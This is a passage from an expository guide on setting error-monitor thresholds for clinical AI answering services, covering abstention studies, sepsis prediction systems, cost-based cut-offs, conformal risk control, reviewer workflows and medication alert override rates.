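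Abstaining made performance worse, as measured by AUROC, which is how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it. MedFuse, a model that combines patient records with chest X-rays, had an AUROC of 0.739 on all cases but 0.705 when averaged over every level of abstention. A model that used only the records fell from 0.681 to 0.625.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to class-dependent miscalibration, in which the model's probabilities are much less accurate for one group of patients than for another. Across all patients, MedFuse's probabilities were off by about 2 percentage points on average. They were off by 49 points for patients who had the condition and by 9 for those who did not. A patient with a rare condition often got a low probability. The system treated this as a confident "no", so it kept the wrong prediction and sent easier cases for review.

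The 49 points partly reflect how rare the conditions are. If 7% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a probability of 7%, the model is perfectly calibrated overall but 93 points off for each patient who is ill. The AUROC also becomes unstable at extreme levels of abstention, when few ill patients remain. The danger remains, because a system that abstains only when its probability is near 50% will not abstain for ill patients to whom it gives a low probability.

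The same pattern appeared in three model designs. Giving rare conditions more weight in training reduced the miscalibration but did not reliably make abstention work.

These models predicted diagnoses and abstained based on their own probabilities, so the results do not measure how well monitors work on written answers. But a monitor trained on few cases of children on dialysis could easily assign a low risk score to a wrong dose for such a child. One safeguard is to send all answers on a short list of high-risk topics to a reviewer, whatever their score. The hospital would have to choose those topics by clinical judgement.

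### A sepsis system that can return "indeterminate"

Hospitals have used an AI system that sometimes withholds its prediction. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) introduces COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency and intensive-care patients. Before scoring a patient, COMPOSER compares the patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, perhaps because many measurements are missing, it returns "indeterminate".

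COMPOSER's developers tested it on more than 6 million prediction windows from two US health systems. It labelled about 20% of the windows without sepsis as indeterminate, and 8% of those with sepsis. In the median cohort, only 1.1% of septic patients got no score in any of their sepsis windows. At a hospital that had not supplied training data, COMPOSER raised 86% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network in intensive care and 78% fewer in the emergency department. It also differed from that network in other ways, so abstention may not explain the whole reduction.

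An indeterminate result means only that the patient's data are unfamiliar, so like an error flag, it leaves the clinician unsure what to do. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how users should treat a patient with an indeterminate result differently from a low-risk one. They suggest splitting these results by cause, so that a result caused by many missing measurements would prompt the clinician to order laboratory tests. A monitor on AI answers could do something similar when it knows the reason for a flag, for example by showing "No source covers this dose", which is more informative than a score of 0.83.

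UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from before the launch with 1,152 from the following five months. In-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%, against the 11.4% expected from earlier trends. The plausible range for the reduction was 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The study had no control group, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

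The result provides little evidence about abstention, because Boussina and colleagues did not report outcomes for indeterminate patients separately. The software alerted a nurse only when the score exceeded a threshold, so an indeterminate result would have looked the same to the nurse as a low score. A clinical answering service should instead distinguish answers that the monitor checked and did not flag from answers it could not assess.

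### Ask the user for missing information

Some wrong answers come from incomplete questions. For example, a model can't adjust a child's dose for dialysis if the question doesn't mention the dialysis. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, trained a probe to detect such questions before the model answers. They had a language model rewrite clear medical exam questions as vague ones, then trained the probe to tell the two versions apart.

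The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to nearly 1.00 on four open models, while semantic entropy reached only 0.45 to 0.62 on the same task. An ordinary error monitor may therefore not detect when a question lacks information, and a hospital that wants the system to ask for the missing details would need a second check. The probe's near-perfect scores call for some caution because a language model wrote all the vague questions, and the probe may partly have learned to recognise that model's style.

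Liu and colleagues then gave the models only vague questions. When the probe flagged one, they replaced it with the original clear version, as if the user had supplied the missing details. Accuracy rose by 5 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model and question set. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 48% to 57% on US licensing-exam questions. These gains are close to an upper limit, because the simulated user always gave a complete and correct reply.

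In the paper's own example, a user asked how to treat an itchy rash, and the system requested the user's age, medical history and current medicines, among other details. The user's reply described the rash and mentioned a new scented lotion but gave none of those three. The ambiguity score still fell from 0.82 to 0.39, below the threshold of 0.5, and the model suggested an antihistamine whose safety depends on age and other medicines. A service should therefore list the facts that each type of question requires, such as weight and kidney function for a child's dose, and withhold the dose until it has them. The probe also can't detect a false fact, such as the wrong weight, in a clear question.

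### Retry with a stronger system

The service can also pass a flagged question to a second system. In the running example, suppose this system corrects 150 of the 250 flagged wrong answers but replaces 24 of the 475 flagged correct answers with wrong ones. Total errors fall from 500 to 374 a month. The 250 wrong answers that the monitor did not flag are unchanged. The benefit depends on how the second system performs on the flagged questions, so its average accuracy is a poor guide.

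*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a router of this kind, which sends a question to a stronger model, or one that can search documents, if a probe scores it as risky. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87 on general-knowledge and academic questions. Bhatnagar and colleagues did not measure how often the second model answered the routed questions correctly, so their work supports the probe more than the router. They reported that accuracy on trivia questions rose from 85.7% to 91.6% when they dropped the riskiest fifth, but elsewhere they put the same model's accuracy on that question set at 56.7%.

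A later version of COMPOSER provides better clinical evidence. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second step added for patients whose sepsis score was in an uncertain range, from 0.5 to 0.75. A language model extracted signs and symptoms from the patient's clinical notes, and a separate calculation ranked the possible diagnoses. For these patients, the system raised an alert only if severe sepsis was among the top five diagnoses and the notes suggested a bacterial infection. Scores above the range triggered an alert directly.

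On 1,746 emergency visits, the share of alerts that were right rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity barely changed (72.9% to 72.1%). When the hospital ran the system in real time on 754 later visits, the share rose from 25.1% to 58.2% and sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. The gain came from adding information that the first model lacked. The language model was no better by itself. It caught only 34% of sepsis cases when working from the notes alone, and 35% of its alerts were right.

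These were alerts about patients, so the figures don't apply to written answers, though the design principle probably does. For the meropenem question, a second system with access to the child's record and the hospital's dosing reference is a better choice than a larger model with neither. If the two answers contradict each other, a person should check, because the disagreement doesn't show which is right.

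### Refer the answer to a person

A referral needs a named reviewer, a deadline and a plan for when nobody replies. COMPOSER, again the nearest working example, sent its alerts to nurses, who decided whether to involve a doctor. Boussina and colleagues chose nurses because they open patients' charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and miss an alert that appears only in an open chart. A hospital should likewise pick a reviewer who will see the referral and can answer it. For a question about a drug dose, that could be the on-call pharmacist, reached by phone or pager.

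The reviewer should see the original question, the patient facts relevant to the answer, the sources the AI used and the time by which the doctor needs a reply. For a short answer such as a dose, it is probably best to hide the AI's version until the reviewer has worked out their own. In the wildlife experiment, participants who saw a wrong prediction were right only 41.9% of the time on those photos, against 50.6% in the other conditions. A pharmacist is far less likely to be swayed than a lay person identifying a photo, but the precaution takes little time. For an answer of several paragraphs, working out an independent version would take too long, and the reviewer needs to see the flagged passage.

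A reviewer's reply to a flag should be quick to give and unambiguous. Nurses could respond to a COMPOSER alert in three ways: no infection suspected, treatment or tests already under way, or "will notify MD immediately". They chose the last for about 55% of alerts and could message the doctor from the same screen. They closed 5.9% of alerts without responding. A reviewer checking a flagged AI answer could mark it correct, replace it with a corrected answer, or pass it to someone more senior.

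The deadline for checking an answer should depend on when the clinical decision has to be made. Suppose the doctor asks at 12:30 and the child's dose is due at 14:00. The pharmacist has until 13:00 to reply, after which the system contacts a second named person. If there is still no reply by 13:20, the system tells the doctor that nobody has checked the answer and opens the dosing reference. These times are illustrative, but each step has to leave enough time for the next.

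Boussina and colleagues don't describe what to do when no reviewer is available. The safest rule is to keep a flagged answer hidden even if the time for review runs out, since the doctor could take its appearance as approval. If treatment can't wait, the doctor in charge decides using the reference and the hospital's usual emergency procedures. A hospital with no pharmacist at night should choose a different action for those hours before it launches the service. It should also check the workload, since reviewing 24 flags a day at ten minutes each would take four hours.

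### When the user is a patient

Patients also ask these systems questions. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which about 31% of US adults said they had used language models for preliminary explanations or advice about symptoms. A warning such as "this dose may be wrong" is less useful to a patient than to a pharmacist, who can look up the dose. The patient may be unable to judge the answer and have nobody to ask.

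The wildlife experiment indirectly supports hiding doubtful answers from lay users. Seeing the AI's prediction moved participants towards it by 11.6 percentage points when they were unsure of their own judgement, but by only 4.5 points when they were confident. Patients asking about unfamiliar symptoms are likely to be unsure. However, the participants were judging wildlife photos rather than asking about their own health, so they didn't face the fear that accompanies a symptom such as chest pain.

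Withholding an answer could falsely reassure patients, since even trained clinicians may have read an AI's silence as a sign that a condition was absent. The message should therefore say that the lack of an answer does not mean the symptom is harmless, and tell the patient how to reach a nurse, pharmacist or doctor. Otherwise the patient may ask a chatbot that has no monitor.

Emergency advice should come from a separate check that does not depend on the monitor. This check should look for danger signs in the patient's message, such as chest pain or an overdose, and direct the patient to emergency care before the model writes anything. In less urgent cases, asking for more information is reasonable if the patient can answer the questions. For example, the system can ask whether the patient takes any other medicines, but it usually should not ask for their kidney function.

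### Match the action to the situation

None of these studies compared the six actions on written clinical answers. The table labels a recommendation "evidence" if researchers measured the action, or the risk it addresses, in a related task, and "judgement" if it rests on reasoning alone.

| Urgency | User | Reviewer available in time? | Severity of possible error | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
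| Minutes | Clinician | No | Serious | Withhold the answer and open a trusted reference | Judgement |
| Hours | Clinician | Yes | Serious | Withhold the answer and refer it, with a deadline | Judgement; the sepsis alerts show only that a similar handover can run in practice |
| Any | Clinician | Either | Serious, and only one item in a list is doubtful | Withhold the item, name it and ask for a separate decision on it | Evidence for the risk of missed treatments; judgement for the remedy |
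| Not urgent | Clinician who can check the answer | No | Minor | Show the answer with a warning | Judgement |
| Time for a reply | Anyone who knows the missing facts | Not needed at first | Any | Ask for the facts, then score the new answer | Evidence, from simulated replies to exam questions |
| Time for a second attempt | Clinician | Not needed unless the answers conflict | Any | Retry with a system that has more information | Evidence, from sepsis alerts |
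| Possible emergency | Patient | Either | Serious | Direct the patient to emergency care without waiting for an answer | Judgement |
| Not urgent | Patient | Yes | Any | Withhold the answer and refer the question to a nurse or pharmacist | Judgement, with weak support from lay people judging photos |
| Not urgent | Patient | No | Any | Withhold the answer and explain how and when to reach a person | Judgement |

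## Set the threshold

Every action in the table above takes somebody's time, and the threshold determines how often those actions are needed. A lower threshold catches more wrong answers but sends more correct ones for checking. The right threshold depends on how bad an uncaught error is compared with an unnecessary check, so choosing it takes a value judgement as well as data.

### When a flag is worth raising

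For a given answer, let p be the probability that it is wrong. Let H be the harm if nobody catches the error, C the cost of checking a flagged answer, and f the chance that a flag on a wrong answer leads someone to correct it. H and C must be in the same unit, such as minutes of staff time or money.

If the system shows the answer without a flag, the expected loss is pH. If it flags the answer, somebody pays C for the check and the error still gets through with probability p(1 − f). Flagging is therefore better when

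C + p(1 − f)H < pH,

which simplifies to

p × f × H > C, or p > C / (f × H).

Suppose an uncaught error is 20 times as bad as a check (H = 20C) and half of the flags on wrong answers lead to a correction (f = 0.5). The cut-off is then 1 / (0.5 × 20) = 0.10. If only one in five of those flags leads to a correction (f = 0.2), the cut-off is 0.25. If C is larger than f × H, the cut-off is above 1 and no flag is worth raising.

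A flag can also do harm. A doctor who sees one may abandon a correct dose and give a worse one. Let g be the chance of this when the answer is correct, and suppose that the harm is again H. The condition becomes

p × f × H > C + (1 − p) × g × H, or p > (C/H + g) / (f + g).

With g = 0.05, the first cut-off rises from 0.10 to about 0.18 and the second from 0.25 to 0.40. Even if checks required no resources, the first cut-off would be 0.09, so flagging everything is not the cautious choice. All these values are illustrative. A hospital can estimate f and g from its own log once the service is running.

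The rule works only if p is a real probability, and a monitor's raw score usually is not. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing a cancer model's predictions by 10. The AUROC stays the same because the patients' ranking doesn't change, but a patient at 40% risk now appears to be at 4% and declines a biopsy. A monitor with the same fault would give an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong a score of 0.04, and a cut-off of 0.10 would let it through. To convert scores into probabilities, the hospital can sort its labelled answers by score, divide them into groups and use the share of wrong answers in each group as the probability of error for scores in that range.

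### Chow's rule and net benefit

The cost rule is a version of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow developed in papers published in 1957 and 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states that a system should abstain when the expected loss from predicting exceeds a fixed cost of rejecting the case. In the notation above, this condition is pH > C, which is the cost rule with f = 1. With a lower f, the condition is pH > C/f, so a check that corrects half of the errors has the same threshold as a perfect check that costs twice as much.

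Franc and colleagues also proved that ranking answers by risk and rejecting those above a cut-off is the best strategy for three different goals. (Ties at the cut-off may need a random choice.) A hospital can assign a penalty to each rejection, set a maximum error rate and answer as many questions as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. It can therefore start from whichever quantity is easiest to state. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), a limit on rejections suits situations where nobody can set the penalty precisely and the bottleneck is how fast people can process rejected cases.

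The proof assumes that the true risk of each answer is known. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimates. A monitor's scores are always estimates, so the formula is a starting point, and the hospital should compare candidate thresholds on labelled answers.

Net benefit, the measure used in decision curve analysis, allows this comparison. Vickers and colleagues explain it with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The cost rule gives the same ratio when H = 20C and f = 0.5. A flag on a wrong answer then prevents an average harm of 10C and costs C, for a net gain of 9C, while a flag on a correct answer loses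 C.

Vickers and colleagues also give a medical parallel to f. If a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10% but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients, it is worth taking only when the patient's risk is above 10%. If the drug cut the risk by 20%, the threshold would be 5%. An action that works more often is worthwhile at a lower risk.

For a cut-off t, and counting answers instead of patients,

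net benefit = true flags − false flags × t / (1 − t).

The next table applies this to the 10,000 monthly answers in the running example, 500 of which are wrong. The stricter threshold, used so far, gives 250 true flags and 475 false ones. A looser threshold catches 400 of the 500 errors but also flags 1,900 correct answers, so about 17% of its 2,300 flags are right.

| Cut-off t | False flags that cancel out one true flag | Flag nothing | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold | Flag everything |
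|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0 | 225 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0 | 197 | 189 | −556 |
| 0.18 | 4.5 | 0 | 144 | −22 | −1,611 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 92 | −233 | −2,667 |

The figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the value of a true flag changes with f. In the top row, where H = 20C and every flag on a wrong answer leads to a correction, the looser threshold is clearly better. At a cut-off of 0.10 the two thresholds are almost equal, and at 0.18 the looser one is slightly worse than having no monitor.

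At a cut-off of 0.10, the looser threshold does worse than the stricter one, even though 17% of its flags are right. The stricter threshold would have raised most of those correct flags anyway. Loosening it adds 1,575 flags, and only 150 of them (9.5%) are on wrong answers, which is below the 10% cut-off. A hospital should judge a looser threshold by the flags it adds. Some of those 1,575 answers probably have a risk above 10%, so a threshold between the two might do better than either.

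The calculation also assumes that people respond to flags equally well under both thresholds. If the extra false alarms lowered f from 0.5 to 0.2, the looser threshold would produce a monthly loss of 700C instead of a gain of 1,700C.

Running the monitor is itself a burden, which Vickers and colleagues call test harm. They estimate it by asking how many patients one would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one true case, then subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit per patient. If a hospital would delay at most 1,000 answers by several seconds each to catch one error, the test harm is 0.001 per answer, or 10 in the units of the table. Test harm is close to zero for a probe but could matter for a monitor that generates ten extra answers.

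### Convert flags into review hours

At five minutes per flag, the stricter threshold requires about 60 hours of checking a month and the looser one about 192. The stricter threshold finds one error for every 14.5 minutes of work. The looser one finds 150 more errors but takes 131 more hours, or about 53 minutes per extra error. If half of those extra errors lead to a correction, each extra correction takes 105 minutes.

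If a check takes a pharmacist five minutes, H = 20C means the hospital is valuing an uncaught error at 100 minutes of pharmacist time. The looser threshold narrowly fails at a cut-off of 0.10 because 105 minutes is more than 100. A ratio of 20 is far too low for some errors. An error that sends a doctor back to look something up might be worth 100 minutes of staff time, but a serious overdose in a two-year-old is much worse.

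If the hospital can't agree on a cost, it can first set the threshold by how many flags its reviewers can check. With 100 hours a month, they can check 1,200 flags, so the threshold should flag the riskiest 12% of answers. Even if there are enough hours over the month, there may be too few reviewers at particular times, and flags raised at night may have to wait for a pharmacist who starts at eight. A threshold based on capacity also doesn't account for harm. If the answers just below it still carry a substantial risk of serious error, the hospital needs more reviewers or a narrower service.

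### What changes when the model improves

A more accurate model makes each flag less likely to be right. If the hospital switches to a model with a 1% error rate and the monitor performs as before, about 9% of flags are right at the stricter threshold and about 4% at the looser one.

H, C and f have not changed, so the cut-off for a worthwhile flag is still 0.10, but the average flag at either threshold is now below it. The stricter threshold used to produce a net gain of 1,775C a month. It now raises 50 true flags, which gain 450C, and 495 false ones, which lose 495C, for a net loss of 45C. The workload falls only from 60 hours to 45, and each error found now takes about 55 minutes of checking.

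The hospital should therefore raise the threshold on the monitor's score. If the new model's errors look the same to the monitor as the old model's did, it can convert the old probabilities by adjusting the odds:

new odds = old odds × (new error odds / old error odds).

Here the error odds have fallen from 5:95 to 1:99, so each answer's odds of being wrong shrink by a factor of about five. A 30% chance of error becomes about 8%, and the cut-off of 0.10 corresponds to 0.37 on the old scale. The assumption is strong, because the mix of errors can change, as it did between smaller and larger models in Tan and colleagues' comparison. The adjustment is useful for planning, but new labelled answers are a better basis for the live threshold.

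### Start from a target error rate

Many hospitals will find it easier to say "no more than 2% of the answers we show may be wrong" than to put a number on H. The risk-coverage curve shows what share of answers the system could still show while meeting such a target. To draw it, testers sort labelled answers from the lowest risk score to the highest. At each possible threshold, they plot coverage against the error rate among the answers still shown, called the selective risk. The curve applies only if the system withholds the answers it flags.

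| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers among those shown |
|---|---|---|
| No flags | 100% | 5.0% |
| Stricter | 92.75% | 2.7% |
| Looser | 77% | 1.3% |

A curve can also show that a target error rate is unachievable in practice. On the biomedical questions in BioASQ, Phillips and colleagues found that semantic entropy and related scores could not bring Ministral 8B's error rate below 15% without withholding nearly every answer. Confidently wrong answers were again the cause, and adding the correctness probe lowered this minimum.

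If a model's error rate μ is above the target α, even a perfect monitor must withhold at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of the answers (Kotte, 2026, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*). To lower its error rate from 5% to 2%, a service with a perfect monitor would have to withhold 306 of every 10,000 answers (3.1%), all of them wrong. Real monitors need to withhold far more, as the table shows. With a 30% error rate and a 5% target, the minimum is 26%. This quick calculation can rule out a target before anyone tunes a threshold.

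The simplest method is to choose the highest threshold that meets the target error rate on labelled answers. But that threshold usually meets the target partly by chance, so the true error rate is higher than it appears. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tried a simple method of this kind on US licensing-exam questions, with a target of 10%. The error rate on new questions was 15.7%.

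A safer method builds in a margin. For each threshold, the testers count the answers that it would let through (n) and the errors among them (E). They then calculate how likely it would be to see E errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly at the target:

probability = Pr[Binomial(n, α) ≤ E].

The testers accept the threshold only if this probability is small, such as below 5%. With a target of 2% and 1,000 answers let through, the threshold passes with 12 errors but fails with 13. The looser threshold in the running example has a true error rate of 1.3%, so it would produce 13 errors on average and fail more often than not, even though it meets the target. Labelling more answers makes such failures less likely. If the testers try several thresholds, they need a stricter standard than 5% for each, because every extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. They should then measure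 the error rate again on the final batch they set aside.

Wang and colleagues used this method on a system that samples eight answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and searches for evidence when they disagree. All eight answers initially agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers scored each unanimous answer by how well the eight explanations supported each other and how many of the eight answers stayed the same after the model saw retrieved counter-evidence.

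Wang and colleagues found that no single threshold passed for all questions, because the margin was never large enough. When they set a separate threshold for the unanimous answers, with a target error rate of 15%, the system could show 55% of them, and 9.0% of those were wrong. With more than twice as many labelled questions, it could show 89%. When they combined two exam collections, no threshold passed, because the collections had different error rates. A hospital may need separate thresholds for departments whose questions differ in difficulty. The targets are far too lenient for drug doses, and all the questions were multiple-choice.

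### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee, whatever the model or monitor. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) start with a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For a clinical service, the loss could be 1 if an answer is wrong and not flagged, and 0 otherwise. This loss meets the condition because lowering the threshold never adds missed errors.

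Suppose the hospital has n labelled answers, and a threshold would leave m wrong ones unflagged. The method picks the highest threshold for which

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next answer is a missed error. With 1,000 labelled answers and a target of 2%, the threshold may leave at most 19 wrong answers unflagged. This guarantees that, on average, the chance of the next answer being both wrong and unflagged is no more than 2%. The guarantee holds even if the monitor is poor, but the hospital will then have more flags to deal with.

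This guarantee covers the share of all answers that are wrong and unflagged, which is 2.5% at the stricter threshold in the running example. It does not cover the share of shown answers that are wrong, which is 2.7% in the same example and can rise as the system becomes more cautious. If a service shows 100 answers, two of them wrong, and a lower threshold removes ten correct ones, the error rate among those shown rises from 2% to 2.2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their method can fail badly for a quantity that can rise in this way.

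Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extended the guarantee to the error rate among shown answers by adding a penalty that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one labelled answer is removed. If the threshold moves three places in the ranking on average, with 1,000 labelled answers and a target of 2%, the guaranteed limit becomes about 2.6%. The penalty is small if the monitor ranks answers well. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes other recent methods for controlling the same error rate, including COIN, whose guarantee, like that of the binomial test above, holds with high probability.

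The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of labelled answers the hospital might have collected, so one unlucky set can give a threshold that misses the target. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that software could miss in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. A hospital that wants confidence in its own threshold should use the binomial test.

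The guarantee also doesn't apply to each type of patient separately. A service can meet a 2% limit overall while missing errors at a much higher rate on questions about children, if those questions are rare.

### How a change in the questions breaks the guarantee

Conformal risk control assumes that new questions come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Suppose a hospital sets its threshold on questions about adults, where 1% of answers are wrong and unflagged. Then the children's wards join, and the rate for their questions is 6%. Once their questions make up 30% of the total, the overall rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%. The service now misses its 2% target, even though the model, monitor and threshold are the same.

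Kotte tested larger changes by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, for finding names in text and answering trivia questions. The target was a 10% error rate among shown answers, and 14 of 16 runs missed it. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new material, so they could have met the target only by withholding many answers. Adjusting the threshold automatically as results came in did not help with these abrupt changes, but it did help when the material changed gradually. In those tests, a fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 settings, and an adjusted one missed it in 1.

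A stricter procedure, which showed an answer only when the accumulated evidence supported doing so, met the target in all 16 runs. It requires feedback on whether both the shown and withheld answers were right. Kotte proved that a method that gets feedback only on the answers it shows cannot guarantee the target under arbitrary change, unless it shows none. A hospital should therefore have clinicians label a sample of withheld answers too.

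If the hospital knows how the mix of questions has changed, it can reweight the labelled answers to match. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this restores the guarantee if each kind of question is still as likely to get a wrong answer as before. For example, if the share of questions about children has doubled, each labelled answer about a child counts for more. This only works if the labelled set already includes such questions, so a hospital that has never tested the service on children should label some answers about them before the children's wards start using it.

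### Use different thresholds for different harms

H is higher for a question about a dose, where a wrong answer can kill, than for one about a clinic's opening hours, where a wrong answer wastes time. The hospital can sort questions into tiers by type before the monitor scores the answers, and calculate a cut-off for each tier from the average harm of an error in that tier.

A tier can also have two thresholds, so that moderately risky answers trigger less work than very risky ones. *Clinical AI Safety Beyond Accuracy* describes this design for diagnostic AI. Software acts alone only on predictions reliable enough to confirm or rule out a condition, and people review the "gray zone" between the two thresholds. The size of that zone indicates the reviewers' workload. The later version of COMPOSER similarly ran a second check only on uncertain scores.

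The cost rule gives both thresholds. Suppose a warning costs C and corrects half of the errors, while referral to a pharmacist costs 4C and corrects 90%. A warning is better than nothing when p is above C / (0.5 × H). Referral is better than a warning when its extra benefit exceeds its extra cost:

p > (4C − C) / ((0.9 − 0.5) × H).

| Harm of an error | H | Show with a warning above | Refer above |
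|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 4C | 0.50 | Never |
| Moderate | 20C | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Serious | 200C | 0.01 | 0.04 |

In the serious tier, the cut-off for referral is below the overall error rate of 5%. Unless the monitor can identify answers with a risk well under 4%, the pharmacist will have to check nearly every answer in this tier. This is the reason for sending every answer on a short list of high-risk topics to a reviewer, whatever its score.

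The table leaves out the harm of abandoning a correct answer. If there were a 5% chance of that, and it did as much harm as the error itself, no warning would be worth showing when the risk of error was below about 9%, however serious the error. The very low cut-offs in the serious tier therefore make sense only if the check rarely overturns a correct answer. A pharmacist with a dosing reference may meet that standard, but a hurried doctor who sees only a warning probably does not.

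Conformal risk control also allows separate limits for errors of different severity. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a hospital can find the threshold for each limit and use the most cautious one. Suppose the hospital allows 2% of answers to be wrong and unflagged, but only 0.2% to be seriously wrong and unflagged. With 1,000 labelled answers, the threshold may leave at most 19 wrong answers unflagged, including at most one serious error. Lowering the limit for serious errors to 0.02% would require at least 4,999 labelled answers, even if the monitor flagged every serious error among them. For very rare and very serious errors, checking every answer is more realistic than a statistical guarantee.

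### Reset the threshold after an update

A new model version changes the error rate, the kinds of error and often the monitor's scores, so the hospital no longer knows how well the old threshold will work. It should run its local test questions through the new version, have clinicians label the new answers and recalculate the threshold. Old labels can't be reused where the answers differ. If possible, the hospital should keep using the old version until this is finished.

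Changing the monitor, instructions, temperature or reference documents requires the same work, as does adding a new group of users. If only the costs change, the labelled answers remain valid and the hospital needs a new cut-off. For example, if the hospital no longer has a night pharmacist, checks at night take longer and lead to fewer corrections, which raises C and lowers f.

Vendors may update a model without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice. A change in the number of flags can also be a sign of an update. At the stricter threshold, the running example produces about 169 flags a week. If flags occurred independently and the model stayed the same, the weekly count would usually fall between about 143 and 195. The switch to a model with 1% errors would lower it to about 127. But the count can stay steady even when the model has changed, because a rise in false alarms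 can offset a fall in true ones.

### Who should set H and C

Developers largely set the performance targets for medical AI, and it is often unclear how much they consider users' preferences, according to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), which introduces a Swedish survey of physicians and the public. A developer can measure how many errors a threshold catches, but it has no special knowledge of how a hospital should weigh a missed overdose against an hour of a pharmacist's time. It may also prefer few flags because each one makes the product look less reliable.

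The hospital's clinical governance group is better placed to set H because it is already responsible for patient safety. The group should include doctors and nurses from the departments that use the service, a pharmacist and patient representatives. Patients bear the harm of a missed error, and they differ in how they weigh it against a delay. The people who do the checks should supply C, based on timed reviews, and include the delay to the waiting doctor. The hospital should measure f and g, since neither is a value judgement. The group should record its reasons along with the numbers so that a later group can tell whether those reasons still apply.

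Few people can say directly how many times worse a wrong dose is than a wasted check. The group can instead adapt the biopsy question that Vickers and colleagues use, which is easier to answer, and ask how many flagged answers in each tier its members would check to find one wrong one. If they say 10, the cut-off is 0.10. Their answer already reflects how often they expect a check to lead to a correction, so the hospital should not divide by f again.

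Members will disagree about how many answers they would check to find one error, but this may not affect which threshold they choose. In the running example, the stricter threshold has the higher net benefit at every cut-off in the table from 0.10 to 0.25, so a member who would check ten answers to find an error should choose the same threshold as one who would check only four. A member who would check 20 should choose the looser threshold, and the group would then have to decide whether finding the extra errors is worth another 131 hours of checking a month.

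## Limit how many flags clinicians see

Hospitals have used alerts on drug orders and alarms on bedside monitors for decades, and clinicians do not act on most of them. This is good reason to doubt an assumption behind the comparison of stricter and looser thresholds, that people respond to each flag equally well however many they receive. The reasons clinicians do not act on warnings are less settled than the term "alert fatigue" implies, and a hospital that misunderstands them may cut the wrong flags.

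### How often clinicians override medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and a set of rules. It shows an alert if it finds a possible allergy, interaction or wrong dose, and the doctor can accept or override the alert. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them.

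Many of those overrides were sound. In most of the studies, reviewers (usually pharmacists or doctors) assessed these decisions, often by comparing the patient's chart with published guidance. They judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study, and the range was wide even for a single type of alert.

| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers found appropriate |
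|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56% to 96% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |
| Prescribing for older patients | 2% to 87% | 14% to 57% |

Two of the intensive-care studies show why the override rate is a poor measure of safety. Clinicians overrode 93% of dose alerts in the first and 97% in the second, but reviewers found 89% of the overrides appropriate in the first and only 44% in the second. Clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed about 10% of all dose alerts in the first study and 54% in the second.

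A doctor who overrides an alert can still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined a year of interaction alerts at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts, or 92%. For 60% of those overrides, the recorded reason was that the doctor would monitor the patient or adjust the dose "as recommended". If the doctors did so, the alerts worked, although the system counted them as overridden. The study did not check whether they did, and the recorded reasons may be unreliable.

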